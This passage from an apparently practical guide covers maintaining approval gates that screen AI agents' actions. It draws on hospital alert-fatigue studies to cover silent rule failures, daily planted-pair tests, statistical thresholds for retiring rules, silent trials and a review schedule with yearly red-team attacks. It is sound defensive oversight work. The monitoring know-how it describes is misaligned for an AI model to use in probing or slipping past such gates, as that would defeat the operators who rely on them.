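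The hospital saved its staff many interruptions, but the study did not measure harm to patients, so we don't know whether doing so was safe. Prescribers cancelled 223 fewer orders after a single interaction alert, and nobody checked how many of those cancellations would have been right. Before an owner removes a rule from a gate, someone should read the cases in which an operator agreed with it.

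Reviewing rules one at a time takes more time and work than switching off a whole level, but Vanderbilt University Medical Center chose to do it in a program called Clickbusters. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes the program as a ten-step review in which staff examined the data and clinical evidence for an alert, discussed possible improvements with the people affected, and tried the changes in a test system before evaluating them. A gate's owner can follow the same order without ten formal steps.

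### Rules that stop working

Rules can also fail without anyone changing them. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving a drug's route, the way a patient takes it. In some cases the rule gave false alerts, and in others it failed to give a needed one. A common cause was a list of routes that wrongly included some that do not carry the drug to the whole body. The nasal spray rule in Shanghai, which let through doubled doses for children, failed for a similarly mundane reason.

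People complain about false alerts but are unlikely to notice missing ones. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) set out to find faulty alerts in a large health system instead of waiting for people to report them.

A gate can fail silently in many ways. A new version of a tool may rename a command, so that a fixed rule no longer matches it. The service that reports who owns a job may start returning errors, which the gate could treat as "no owner". A vendor may replace the model behind the agent or the classifier, so that the same instructions produce different decisions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review within about three weeks of Trajectory Labs' test.

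Counting how often each rule flags something will reveal some of these faults. If a rule normally produces 20 flags a week, a week with none almost certainly means that the rule is broken or the work has changed. The method fails for rare dangers, because a rule that normally produces one flag a month has a 14% chance of producing none in two months even if it is working.

The owner can run an automatic test every day on the rules for actions where a silent failure would do the most harm. In this test, which takes seconds, software sends the gate a dangerous action, altered so that it can't do damage, and a closely matched harmless one. It warns the owner if the gate judges either one wrongly.

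### Deciding which rules to retire

The pressure that raises severity levels also discourages people from removing warnings. The Johns Hopkins study notes that institutions may worry about the legal consequences of turning alerts off. If a hospital keeps an alert that everyone ignores, the blame for an injury is more likely to fall on the prescriber who clicked past it.

The best remedy is probably to make removing a rule a normal, documented decision by several people. Patient Safety Solutions' *ECRI Partnership Whitepaper on Alert Fatigue* (2021) summarizes advice that hospitals adopt a plan for governing their alerts and monitor them with specific measures. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that those who govern alerts and those who use them have different priorities, and it recommends involving users in maintaining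 and retiring alerts. For a gate, the group that decides might consist of its owner, two operators and someone responsible for the systems that a mistake would damage.

The group also needs to know how many flags to review before judging that a rule's flags aren't worth reading. If reviewers read *n* of them and find none correct, the true share of correct flags could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Suppose each correct flag prevents harm that costs *H*, and reading a flag costs *c*. The flags are clearly not worth reading only when 3*H*/*n* is less than *c*, so reviewers need to read more than 3*H*/*c* flags without finding a correct one.

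At the earlier figure of 50 cents to read a request, the owner can retire a rule against a $20 nuisance after 120 reviewed flags. A rule against $1,000 of damage would need 6,000, which few teams will review. The owner therefore can't justify retiring a rule against a very costly harm by counting flags. Instead, the owner should narrow the rule by having it check another fact that separates harmless cases from harmful ones, or change "ask" to "block" if the agent has an easy alternative.

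Before retiring or narrowing a rule, the owner can let it run silently for a month, recording what it would have flagged without alerting anyone. Reviewers then look at the hidden flags and at what happened after each one. Penda and the hospital in Zurich hid the results of their checks from some clinicians in much the same way. For a rule against severe harm, the old version should stay active while the new one runs silently.

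Tightening a rule needs evidence too. After an incident, the owner should add the harmful action and a nearly identical harmless one to the test set, revise the rule, and rerun every old case. The group should also check how many extra requests the change would have caused in the past month. If the total would be more than operators can read, something else has to come out of the "ask" level.

### A review schedule

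Classen and colleagues advise hospitals to test their systems at least once a year and after upgrades. A gate needs testing more often because its models, tools and tasks change faster. The intervals below are starting points for a team that uses agents every day.

| When | What to do | Who decides | What would justify a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | Run planted pairs for the most dangerous actions | The owner | A single wrong answer |
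| Every week | Check for rules whose counts have jumped or stopped, and read a sample of flags and reversals | The owner | A confirmed fault, such as a failed lookup |
| Every month | Review the rules that cause the most requests, and the hidden flags from silent trials | The group | Enough reviewed flags for the cost of the harm, including those that operators agreed with |
| Before any new model, tool or rule goes live | Run the full test set, including the cases kept back | The owner | No miss among the most dangerous actions, and no clear rise in either error rate |
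| After an incident | Add the case and its twin, then revise and retest | The group, with whoever runs the damaged system | The revised rule catches the case at an acceptable cost in requests |
| Every year | Commission new attacks and relabel a sample of old cases | Someone who did not build the gate | Misses that the team's own tests did not find |
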